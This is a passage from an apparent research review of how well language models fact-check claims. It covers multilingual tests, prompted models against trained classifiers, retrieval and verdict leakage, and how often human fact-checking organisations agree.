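Nearly all the tests so far were in English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, from June 2025, covers 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers around the world rated between 2007 and 2024. Five models had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". The researchers counted partly false or misleading claims as false, including those PolitiFact rated Half True.

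The reported accuracy figures must leave out the claims on which a model gave no verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy is given as 73%, but it declined to judge 43% of the claims, so it could have been right on at most 57% of all of them. The third column below multiplies each model's accuracy by the share of claims it answered.

| Model | Accuracy on answered claims | No verdict | Correct, out of all claims | Accuracy, stated as fact | Accuracy, expressed as opinion |
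|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 43% | 42% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 17% | 58% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 10% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 26% | 41% | 45% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53% | 37% | 34% | 43% | 61% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it answered, but it gave fewer correct answers in total than GPT-3.5 Turbo or the small Llama model. Which matters more depends on what happens to the claims it leaves open. The accuracies are hard to judge without knowing the share of false claims, which is usually high in fact-checkers' archives. As with PolitiFact's claims, the models mostly did better on claims from after their training cutoff, perhaps for the same reasons.

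The researchers broke the errors down by language and topic only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its error rate was 50% in Serbian, no better than chance, 46% in Arabic and 42% in Polish, but 17% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. By topic, it was highest for the economy and the environment, at 37%, and lowest for health and pandemics, at 22%. The range was wider for narrower groups of claims. The model misjudged 68% of older Serbian claims about the economy and environment that were stated as facts, but only 5% of newer German claims about health that were expressed as opinions.

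The amount of text available in each language does not seem to explain the differences in accuracy. Polish and Arabic are well represented online, and so is Italian, where the odds of a correct answer were half those for English. The fact-checkers also differ from one language to another. If the Dutch ones mostly debunk viral hoaxes and the Serbian ones mostly check politicians' figures, a model that leans towards "false" will look much better in Dutch, however well it understands either language. A fair comparison would need the same claims in several languages.

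All five models scored 10 to 19 points lower on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the claims, counting one as opinion if its wording expressed a belief, a judgement or an interpretation. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 48. GPT-3.5 Turbo classed 60% of the claims as opinions, which is a little odd because fact-checkers avoid opinions. But the sorting depended on how people phrased their claims, so an "opinion" may still contain something a journalist can check.

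The researchers suspect that the models rely on tone and plausibility, which are easier to read in an opinion, while judging a plain statement of fact takes specific knowledge. Opinions could also be easier because more of them are false, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still did better on them in a regression that controlled for the claim's language, age and verdict. Its odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times higher for opinions. The researchers report no such regression for the other models.

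The test is easier for the models than real use would be. Before it began, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 removed almost 20,000 of about 87,000 claims because the text alone did not contain enough information to verify them. The researchers then removed another 5,204 that depended on an image or video. Someone who checks posts on social media would encounter both kinds of claim.

### Prompted models against trained classifiers

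There is less evidence than one would expect that zero-shot models are a safer choice than classifiers when the source changes. One would expect them to be safer because they work without the thousands of labelled examples that a classifier needs.

When the training and test texts come from the same source, trained models do much better than prompted ones on articles and headlines. Maggini and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten datasets in five languages. One was FakeNewsNet, where the average text is about 17 tokens, the length of a headline. On that dataset, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.945 after training on the labelled examples. The best prompted model, Mistral-Nemo with a chain-of-thought prompt, reached an F1 of 0.623 and an accuracy of 68%, lower than the 74% accuracy of always answering "true".

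The gap is partly due to the format of the answers. On a Spanish set in which half of the articles were fake, the same model and prompting method were right only 17% of the time. Random guessing should get about half right, so many of the model's answers were probably unreadable or had the labels reversed. Because the training and test items came from the same collections, the trained models could also benefit from recognizing habits of particular publishers, which would not help them elsewhere.

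Verhoeven and colleagues tested how much a trained classifier's performance drops when the source changes. They collected 4.2 million articles that 488 publishers released between 2017 and 2022. They labelled each article reliable or unreliable, using its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers. They then trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, several times, each time leaving out one kind of article. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

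| Articles kept out of training | Score on familiar articles | Score on the articles kept out |
|---|---|---|
| About COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| From conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| On certain topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| From the smaller publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| From other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| From left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| From other "questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |
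| From right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Llama 3 8B, given only an instruction, scored 0.25 on the whole collection. The trained classifier scored higher, even on topics, publishers and years that were not in its training data. The only exceptions were unfamiliar right-leaning and "questionable" publishers, on which it scored below 0.25. Llama took about 70 hours to label the collection on one graphics processor, while training and testing a classifier took about 12.5 hours.

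Larger models reversed the result on a sample of 28,000 articles, where DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.46 and the trained classifier 0.41. Verhoeven and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the models' written reasoning often referred to prior knowledge of the publishers quoted in an article. A publisher's reputation helps predict a label that depends on the publisher, but the models would probably do worse on a new website that has no reputation. The sample also gave small publishers, on which the classifier does worst, more weight than the full collection does.

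A label for a whole publisher is a rough substitute for checking whether each article is true. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from publishers of every kind and judged only 30 of them not credible in themselves. Most of what an unreliable publisher prints may be ordinary news.

The COVID-19 row shows no loss in performance for this classifier, which is surprising because Xu and Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Offline Models and Online LLMs in Fake News Detection*, use the pandemic as a prime example of news that older classifiers could not handle. The classifier probably held up because the same publishers appear in the training and test data, and they wrote about the virus much as they wrote about everything else.

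Classifiers trained on other subjects did perform worse on COVID-19 news. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, tested several detectors on news about politics, entertainment and COVID-19. They trained each detector once with examples from the test subject and once with examples from only the other two subjects. The table gives the F1 scores of two of these detectors, M3FEND and MMHT, and of GPT-4o mini, which they apparently prompted without any training.

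| Subject of the test | M3FEND, subject included in training | M3FEND, subject left out | MMHT, subject included in training | MMHT, subject left out | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92% | 65% | 95% | 74% | 64% |
| Entertainment | 82% | 64% | 87% | 72% | 43% |
| COVID-19 | 83% | 64% | 89% | 71% | 62% |

Without training examples from the subject being tested, M3FEND was hardly better than GPT-4o mini on politics and COVID-19. MMHT held up better, but it also uses data on which users shared each story, which a text-only model lacks. GPT-4o mini again did worst on entertainment. Judging by these results, a change of subject removes most of a trained classifier's advantage but does not put the small prompted model ahead.

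Short political claims are the only kind of text on which zero-shot models have a lead, and it is modest. On LIAR with two labels, GPT-4 got 66.5% in the test by Pelrine and colleagues. Hasan and colleagues got 62.4% from word counts, practically the same as the 62.0% that an earlier study reported for RoBERTa. Artificially balancing the six ratings in the training set made no real difference to the classifiers. A change of source did not cause the classifiers' problem here, since Hasan and colleagues trained and tested on statements from the same website.

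Training probably helps less on claims because they lack the clues that an article's style and source provide, while a large model can still draw on what it has learned about the subject. Training is probably the better choice when labelled articles from the same publishers are available. A large model is the obvious starting point when there is only a claim, or no labels, though its score on PolitiFact claims will be a poor guide to how well it does on celebrity gossip or in Polish.

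### Falsehoods written by language models

Most of the falsehoods in these tests came from people, and many are badly written. False articles from a language model may lack the sensational wording and spelling mistakes that could give them away. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried 5,880 times to obtain false or misleading articles from seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attempts failed because the model refused. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, with web search, check the resulting articles.

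The invented articles typically combined real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with experts and contact persons who do not exist. Much more of the text was true when a model distorted a genuine news story. Depending on the prompt, 25% to 83% of the claims in distorted stories were true, compared with about 96% in the originals and 10% to 53% in invented articles. A detector that relies on real names and familiar institutions would find many of them in these fake articles.

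On average, an article cost 1.5 US cents to generate and 18 cents to check, mostly because of the web searches. The ratio of checking cost to generation cost ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which generates an article for about a tenth of a cent. Eighteen cents is still cheap for a single article, but more spending on web searches would not have settled some of the claims, because they required an expert or records that are not public.

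Huang and colleagues measured the burden of checking and did not test how often a model labels such articles correctly. The closest result on that question is from Chen and colleagues, who found that models without search did little better than chance on recent news stories that GPT-4o had altered. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but any model without search has very little information for checking a lightly altered story about last week's events.

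## Tests in which the model is given evidence

A model with a search engine can look up last week's events or a figure it never learned. In this method, called retrieval, a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In most tests, retrieval has raised scores by a few points at best. The large gains, of 0.5 or more in macro F1, come from tests in which the model could read the fact-checkers' own verdict.

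### How retrieval works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The program, or the model itself, turns the claim into a search query.
2. A search engine or a database returns the documents that match the query best.
3. The program pastes titles and short extracts, whole pages, or summaries of them into the prompt.
4. The model reads the claim and the documents and returns a label.

Some systems let the model decide how much to search. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each claim with its author and date. The model could answer at once or write a Google query, read ten result previews, and then answer or search again, up to three times. Adding longer extracts from the pages did not improve the results.

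To check Donald Trump's claim that Ted Cruz was mathematically out of the race for the Republican nomination, the model looked up the delegate count and correctly chose Mostly True. It wrongly answered "false" to a claim about a beer brand because the search results described the company as American. Foreign investors had bought the company, and PolitiFact had rated the claim True.

A wrong label can come from a bad query, from missing or outdated pages, or from poor judgement of good pages, and the final score doesn't show which. To help separate these causes, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) gave ten models the same fixed packets of evidence, so that differences between their verdicts could not come from the search.

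### Small gains when researchers hide the fact-checks

A web search for a PolitiFact claim often finds PolitiFact's article about it. To test whether a model can check a claim for itself, researchers have to remove such pages. Quelle and Bovet excluded PolitiFact's pages from the search results for its claims. The table gives their two-way scores for claims with each rating, with Half True counted as true.

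| PolitiFact rating | GPT-3.5, no search | GPT-3.5, search | GPT-4, no search | GPT-4, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 49% | 68% | 71% | 85% |
| Mostly True | 42% | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Half True | 36% | 52% | 52% | 67% |
| Mostly False | 80% | 71% | 69% | 56% |
| False | 82% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Pants on Fire | 92% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Average | 64% | 73% | 75% | 78% |

Search mainly made the models more likely to call a claim true. GPT-3.5's average on the three true ratings rose from 43% to 62%, while its average on the three false ones stayed at 84%. GPT-4 gained ten points on the true ratings and lost four on the false ones, largely on claims rated Mostly False, so its overall gain was three points. On the full six-way scale, search raised GPT-3.5's average from 25% to 28% and lowered GPT-4's from 37% to 34%.

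The average scores with and without search may cover somewhat different claims. With 500 claims for each rating, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but most of the published ones are not. Quelle and Bovet evidently left some claims out, probably those on which the model chose to answer "uncertain".

Quelle and Bovet also tested GPT-3.5 on fact-checked claims in 14 languages, with up to 500 claims for each. Without search, the model did better in every language except Thai when they first translated the claims into English. F1 rose from 36% to 72% for Persian and from 27% to 67% for Telugu, but only from 82% to 84% for Turkish. The benefit of search was less clear. For claims translated into English, search raised accuracy in 12 of 13 languages but F1 in only seven, and both scores fell for Turkish. Quelle and Bovet point out that fact-checkers in different countries choose different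 kinds of claims, so the scores cannot be used to rank the languages by difficulty.

Accuracy rose over the years and did not fall abruptly after the models' training cutoff in September 2021, with or without search. Quelle and Bovet suggest that later training on human feedback may have taught the models about newer events. The changing mix of PolitiFact's claims, which also affected Chen and colleagues' results, is at least as likely an explanation. The claims end in 2022, so little more than a year of them came after the cutoff.

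Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, ran a larger test on 17,856 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to January 2024. They left out social media posts, which PolitiFact mostly rates false, and merged Pants on Fire with False. They gave four of Meta's Llama 3 models one worked example for each label, so the test is not strictly zero-shot. The evidence was the top ten search results for each claim. They excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any extract with words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk".

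| Model | Macro F1 on five ratings, no evidence | With web evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The gains are small but consistent, and with so many claims they are too large to be sampling error. The smallest model gained 0.04 on five ratings and 0.07 on three, against 0.04 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the figures don't support Sahitaj and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit most from evidence. They also found no statistically significant difference between the models' gains in F1.

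Fontana and colleagues used the strictest filter, with Google returning only pages from before the claim. They tested open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, which could make one search. The model received the top three results as extracts, full pages or its own summaries. In other runs it searched Wikipedia, apparently without a date limit.

Fontana and colleagues report in their results section that accuracy improved with material from Google and Wikipedia, most of all with summaries. But they write in the conclusion that external knowledge did not improve performance, and the wording in the abstract is "does not significantly enhance". They probably found a small gain and considered it unimportant.

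The models were much weaker on true claims than on false ones. The best F1 for true claims was lower than the worst F1 for false claims. Part of this gap comes from the mix of claims, since the test had 305 true claims and 745 false ones. A model that judged 60% of each group correctly would have an F1 of 0.47 for true claims and 0.68 for false ones.

RoBERTa, which Fontana and colleagues trained on labelled claims from the same collection, did better than all the prompted models, with or without search. Trained classifiers tend to do well on claims from the source they were trained on. This is still a poor result for retrieval, because RoBERTa was given only the claim.

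### When the search can find the verdict

DeVerna and colleagues used OpenAI's and Google's own search functions at the default settings, without filtering the results, because they wanted to test the products that people use. With search, GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.76, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.23 to 0.57. The score fell from 0.32 to 0.27 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.25 for its reasoning version.

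The Gemini models seem to have made little use of search. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the reasoning version included none. GPT-4o gave at least one address in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim it was judging.

GPT-4o was right on 77% of all claims with search and 27% without it. Even if it was right every time it linked to the PolitiFact article, it must have been right on at least 57% of the other claims. Other sources may have helped it with those. It may also have read PolitiFact's verdict without linking to it, or found another fact-checker's article on the same claim.

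The next table compares these results with those of the filtered tests. The scores are macro F1, except for GPT-4's, which are average recall over the six ratings.

| Model | Evidence the model could read | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Google results without PolitiFact's pages | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (five ratings) | Web extracts without known fact-checks | 0.31 | 0.35 |
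| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google's built-in search | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's built-in search, PolitiFact included | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | Nine summaries of PolitiFact articles, verdicts included | 0.26 | 0.90 |

The tests used different models, search tools and claims, so the table cannot prove that access to the verdict caused the large gains. But no test that hid the fact-checks produced a gain close to 0.5.

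### Summaries that contain the answer

The last row of the table comes from the experiment that gave DeVerna and colleagues' paper its title. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, including those about every claim in the test. Two people compared 100 of the summaries with the articles and found minor errors in at most three.

For each claim, the program searched this database for the summaries closest in meaning to the speaker's name and the claim. It put the top three, six or nine into the prompt and told the model to use the most relevant ones. Macro F1 rose for every model, by 233% on average. The best ordinary model, GPT-4o, reached 0.90, or 0.92 with web search as well.

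The percentage makes the improvement look larger than it is. Llama 3.2 11B has the biggest gain, 351%, because it started from 0.15, but it ended at only 0.66. The average also counts each ordinary model three times, once for each number of summaries. Counting every set-up once, with six summaries, gives an average gain of about 211%, or 0.53 in macro F1. That is still a huge effect, but the summaries contained more than evidence.

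Each summary ended with the rating, in the form "(PolitiFact verdict: False)". The summary of the article about the tested claim was among the first three in 96% of cases, and it was usually first. The prompt for the claim about Bill Gates and McDonald's french fries would therefore almost certainly have contained a summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim, including the correct label. A simple program that found the summary about the same claim and copied the rating could have scored above 90% without weighing any evidence.

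The test therefore measures whether a system can find a published fact-check and reproduce its rating. Even with six summaries in the prompt, the small model Llama 3.2 3B was right on only 41% of the claims. Fontana and colleagues also gave models the fact-checking article about each claim, including the verdict. The best model, Llama 3 70B, had an F1 of about 0.9 for false claims but sometimes little more than 0.6 for true ones.

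The stronger models did not always copy the rating from the summary either. GPT-4o with search and six summaries missed about 295 of the 821 Pants on Fire claims. The right summary was absent from the top six for only about 2% of all claims, or roughly 120. Even if all of those were Pants on Fire claims, there were well over 100 cases in which the model had the right rating in its prompt and chose another, usually False. It may have applied the definitions it had been given and found these claims wrong but not ridiculous.

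DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", not by how they reason about it. The experiment supports part of this, since the models clearly lacked the information and the better ones used it when they were given it. The researchers also have a practical case, because false claims recur and a chatbot that reliably found existing fact-checks would save people a lot of trouble. They say designers would have to keep the database up to date, and they list breaking news among the things they did not test.

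But the evidence does not show that models reason well enough, because the summaries they were given included the verdict along with the facts that supported it. The researchers could separate the two by deleting the verdict from each summary, or by removing the matching summary and leaving only fact-checks of related claims, which is all that a database can offer when a claim is new. Finding the matching summary was also easier than it would be in use, because the program searched with PolitiFact's own wording of the claim. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Bill Gates grows the potatoes for McDonald's will phrase it differently.

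### Verdict leakage

Researchers ran into the same problem before chatbots existed. Hansen and colleagues trained classifiers on PolitiFact claims and the top ten Google extracts for each, after removing PolitiFact's own pages. BERT judged the claims better when it was given only the extracts, with a macro F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the claim alone and 0.29 for both.

A program that does not read the claim cannot check it. Hansen and colleagues give the example of "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". Searches for the two claims could return the same pages, and a program that reads only the pages would have to give both claims the same label. The researchers concluded that something in the search results reveals the verdict, but did not establish what.

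In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) found a likely answer in leaked evidence, meaning search results that come from a fact-check or discuss its verdict. They looked for such evidence in the search results for 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, the collection that supplied Hansen and colleagues' data. Removing the original fact-check is not enough, because other fact-checkers cover the same claim and other websites repeat the verdict. For example, one extract from Pinterest attributes a story about the singer Merle Haggard to "fake news reports".

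An automatic search for telltale web addresses and phrases found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the claims. The researchers checked 100 of these claims by hand and confirmed leaks for 97. They also found leaks for 32 of 100 claims that the search had not flagged, so the real share is about 77%. BERT, trained on claims and extracts, correctly labelled 59% of the PolitiFact claims with detected leaks and 26% of those without detected leaks. The two groups have different mixes of ratings, but the effect also appeared when the researchers tested the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence.

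A zero-shot model cannot learn from thousands of examples to look for words such as "hoax", as trained classifiers can, but it does not need to, because it can read that a fact-checker has called the claim false.

Glockner and colleagues also argue that for many false claims no direct counter-evidence exists until a fact-checker writes it. For example, nobody had published a page directly contradicting the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. PolitiFact refuted it by tracing it to the mistaken assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil extracted from sharks.

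One study examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 claims. In 20 cases the fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 they had to trace the claim to its source and show that the source was unreliable or that the speaker had misread it. A system that searches for the words of a claim and looks for a contradiction could therefore refute only about a quarter of these claims. Models that can run several searches may be able to trace a source themselves, so this proportion may not hold for current systems, but the test would have to give them the speaker and context.

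Researchers have tried several ways to keep fact-checkers' verdicts out of the evidence. Quelle and Bovet blocked PolitiFact's website, but this does not exclude news reports about its fact-checks. Sahitaj and colleagues blocked certain words as well as fact-checkers' websites, but their searches could still return information published after the claim. One of their claims came from a *New York Times* editorial of June 2017, which stated that a map from Sarah Palin's political committee had incited the shooting of the congresswoman Gabby Giffords. The search results included a report from August 2017 that the newspaper had issued a correction. Llama 3.3 70B cited the correction and correctly answered "false", but the correction was not available on the day the editorial was published.

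*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) takes its evidence from the fact-checking article, using GPT-4o mini to delete every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. This is a much fairer test of judgement than giving the model summaries with ratings attached. It doesn't show whether a model could have found the evidence, since a journalist had already selected it, and some of it, such as an expert's reply to the journalist, may not have existed before the fact-check.

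A date limit on evidence, like that of Fontana and colleagues, comes closest to the situation of someone who sees a claim on the day it appears. It also excludes legitimate evidence published soon afterwards, so the scores may underestimate how well a model would do for a reader who asks a week later. Using claims newer than the model does not by itself keep fact-checkers' verdicts out of the evidence, because a model with search can find a fact-check published the day before.

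### Which sources the models cite

DeVerna and colleagues also recorded which sources the two GPT models with search cited. The models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news organisations and government websites. PolitiFact was the most frequently cited source, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also prominent. According to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, nearly 99% of the sources counted as generally credible on the scale of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news websites.

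The cited sources leaned left overall. DeVerna and colleagues measured this with a dataset that scores each website from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter between 2011 and 2022) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The most common score among the citations was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score. The lean remained when they excluded PolitiFact and when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with another measure of reliability.

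They do not establish the cause. The models or their search tools may favour sources scored as left-leaning, or accurate sources may have more left-leaning audiences. The score is based on who shares a website, so a government health page shared mostly by Democrats would count as left-leaning whatever its content. The set of claims may also matter, since the most relevant page for nearly all of them was PolitiFact's.

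DeVerna and colleagues warn that the lean could undermine trust in chatbots that present themselves as judges of truth. The lean does not necessarily make the labels less accurate. A more direct test would compare the models' errors on claims by Democrats and by Republicans and count how often the errors favour the speaker.

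## Studies of the verdicts themselves

All the scores so far are calculated with a fact-checker's verdict as the right answer. If another careful fact-checker would have rated a claim differently, a model can lose points for a defensible label, and even an excellent human fact-checker would score below 100%. How far below depends on how often fact-checkers agree and on which claims they check.

### Which claims get a verdict

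According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, the staff look for checkable statements that matter, and also ask whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. Readers send in suggestions, and Facebook and TikTok flag posts that they suspect are inaccurate. The flagged posts may be one reason the share of False ratings has grown.

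Because of these questions, fact-checkers seldom check a statement that sounds right, so the true claims in the archive are mostly ones that sounded wrong to somebody. A model that relies on plausibility will do badly on them, but it might do much better on the ordinary true statements in a politician's speech. Low recall on PolitiFact's true claims may therefore exaggerate how often a model would reject true statements in general.

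Other fact-checkers choose claims differently. Snopes follows its readers' interests, and FactCheck.org usually drops a claim that appears to be true, as Markowitz, Levine and colleagues explain in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (2023). *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a collection of 880 sentences from the 2016 American presidential debates that records which sentences each of nine fact-checking sources had picked. All nine picked the same sentence only once. Seven agreed on 12 sentences, and four agreed on 97.

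The choice of claims also makes the speaker's name a misleading clue. A politician may make many uncontroversial true statements that PolitiFact never checks, so a program that learns to distrust the name has learned more about PolitiFact's choices than about the politician. Pelrine and colleagues left LIAR's speaker data out of their tests for this reason.

### How editors settle a rating

Before the three editors choose a rating, they and the reporter discuss four questions: whether the statement is literally true, whether someone could read it another way, whether the speaker gave evidence, and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements. If the editors disagree, two votes decide the rating.

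PolitiFact calls its past decisions its "jurisprudence". A zero-shot model gets the definitions of the ratings but not these precedents, unless it learned them in training. It may therefore apply the definitions sensibly and still choose a different rating from editors who remember how they rated similar claims.

Verdicts also depend on what was known when they were made. IVN, a news site for independent voters, criticises PolitiFact for rating Barack Obama's promise that Americans could keep their health insurance Half True in 2012 and judging it more harshly a year later. Such a change is not necessarily an admission of error, but it may leave a test set with two different verdicts on nearly the same sentence.

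### How often two newsrooms agree

Researchers usually measure agreement by finding claims that two organisations both checked. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios". *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reviews other work, including a study of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 election.

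| Organisations | Period | Claims checked by more than one | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* | 2013 to 2016 | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| PolitiFact and Snopes | 2016 to 2022 | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Five Brazilian organisations | 2022 | 142 | 97 (68%) |

Few claims are checked by more than one organisation. Lim's 77 claims each appeared twice among 1,503 fact-checks, so about one check in ten had a counterpart. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 claims from 39 organisations and found that more than one organisation had checked only 7,327 of them, or 6%. For the great majority of claims, a test has no second verdict to compare with the first.

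Some agreement comes about by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet critical of fact-checkers, cites a kappa of 0.47 from Lim's article. With an observed agreement of 64%, that implies an expected chance agreement of about 31%. In a 2017 draft, whose abstract appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and called it "much lower than what is acceptable for social scientific coding".

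Lim found that the two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, and much less on claims in the middle of the scale, in the range of Half True and Mostly False. Lim's draft claimed that 14 of 70 statements received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), which now owns PolitiFact, checked the draft's tables and found no claim that one organisation rated fully true and the other fully false.

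Lim got the "opposites" by splitting both five-step scales in two, with Half True and Two Pinocchios on the true side. Poynter counted 15 such cases among 71 claims. In seven of them the two ratings were only one step apart, such as Mostly False from PolitiFact and Two Pinocchios from the *Post*. The other eight must have been two or three steps apart, which is harder to excuse. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, objected that the scales do not line up step for step, since Two Pinocchios could mean either Half True or Mostly False.

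### One contradiction in 749 claims

Lee and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. Their program compared the wording of 11,639 Snopes claims with that of 10,710 PolitiFact claims and found matches for 749 of the Snopes claims. They merged the ratings False and Pants on Fire, then read the 228 cases where the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
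| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and called the claim Unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned a 2014 column by Ben Carson, who wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated a claim about the column Mostly True. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and chose Mostly False.

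Lee and colleagues' count of one contradiction understates the disagreement that matters when testing language models. Snopes rated the claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up, although their salaries had not. Lee and colleagues reasonably count this as a difference in focus, but a test that used PolitiFact's rating as the correct answer would mark a model wrong for answering "False".

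A better estimate leaves out the 57 pairs whose claims were not really the same and the 98 in which Snopes used a category of its own. Of the remaining 594 pairs, 521 (88%) had the same rating. This rate is much higher than Lim's 64%, probably because Snopes mostly checks rumours, many of which are simply false, while Lim's claims came from candidates for office.

Fact-checkers also seem to agree more about politicians' statements when the question is less detailed. Markowitz and colleagues looked for 513 statements by Donald Trump as president, all rated Half True or lower by PolitiFact, in the *Washington Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims, and found 77.4% of them. The two organisations agreed moderately on how misleading the statements were and almost completely on whether they were misleading at all.

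The near-complete agreement is partly a result of how the comparison was designed. The database contains only statements that the *Post* had already judged false or misleading, so any match for one of the 513 meant that both fact-checkers had objected to it. Only the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True could reveal a contradiction, and the researchers searched for those by identical wording, which would miss a paraphrase.

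### What this does to a model's score

A second newsroom would probably score far below 100% on the six-way test. On politicians' statements, Lim's figure suggests about 64%, though with only 77 claims the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 74%. That figure is for a five-step scale, and separating False from Pants on Fire would lower it further. The 42% that o1 scored in the test by DeVerna and colleagues is still poor, but the gap to a professional may be closer to 20 points than to 58.

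This limit moves with the mix of claims. Suppose that a second newsroom would match 40% of PolitiFact's Half True and Mostly False ratings and 80% of the rest. These two ratings make up about 38% of LIAR's test set and 20% of LIAR-New, so the newsroom would score

0.62 × 80% + 0.38 × 40% ≈ 65% on LIAR

0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 40% = 72% on LIAR-New

The 40% and 80% are invented, but models can reach a higher maximum score on a test with more clear falsehoods. A model can therefore seem to improve just because it was switched to such a test.

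In the two-way version, errors in the verdicts also hide part of the difference between models. If a model puts a share *a* of claims on the correct side, the verdicts are wrong for a share *e*, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The second term counts claims where the model and the verdict are both wrong, which the test scores as correct. Lim's draft allows a rough estimate of *e*, the share of verdicts on the wrong side. The two organisations put 15 of 71 claims, or 21%, on different sides. If each put 12% of claims on the wrong side, independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21% of them. With *e* at 12%, a perfect model would score 88%, one that is right 80% of the time would score 73%, and one that is right 70% of the time would score 65%. The ten-point gap between the last two shrinks to less than eight points,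 so a test needs more claims to detect it.

A model that imitates PolitiFact, by remembering its verdicts or finding them with a search engine, can score above any independent fact-checker. A six-way score well above what a second newsroom could reach is therefore a reason to suspect that the model has seen the verdicts.

Pelrine and colleagues came closer to testing whether PolitiFact's evidence leads to its verdict. They gave GPT-4 the full fact-checking article for each LIAR-New claim with the final verdict deleted. With two labels, the August 2023 version reached a macro F1 of 90.7%, compared with 98.6% when the verdict was left in. The March 2023 version reached only 78.7%. This suggests that a model given the same evidence usually reaches the same side of the two-way rating as the editors. But the journalist chose and arranged that evidence to support the rating, so the experiment probably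 overstates how well someone starting from scratch would agree.

One of the researchers also read a small sample of the explanations GPT-4 gave when it scored claims without the article. Many of the explanations for "wrong" labels seemed at least partly reasonable, especially when the score was near the middle of the 0 to 100 scale.

### The charge of partisan bias

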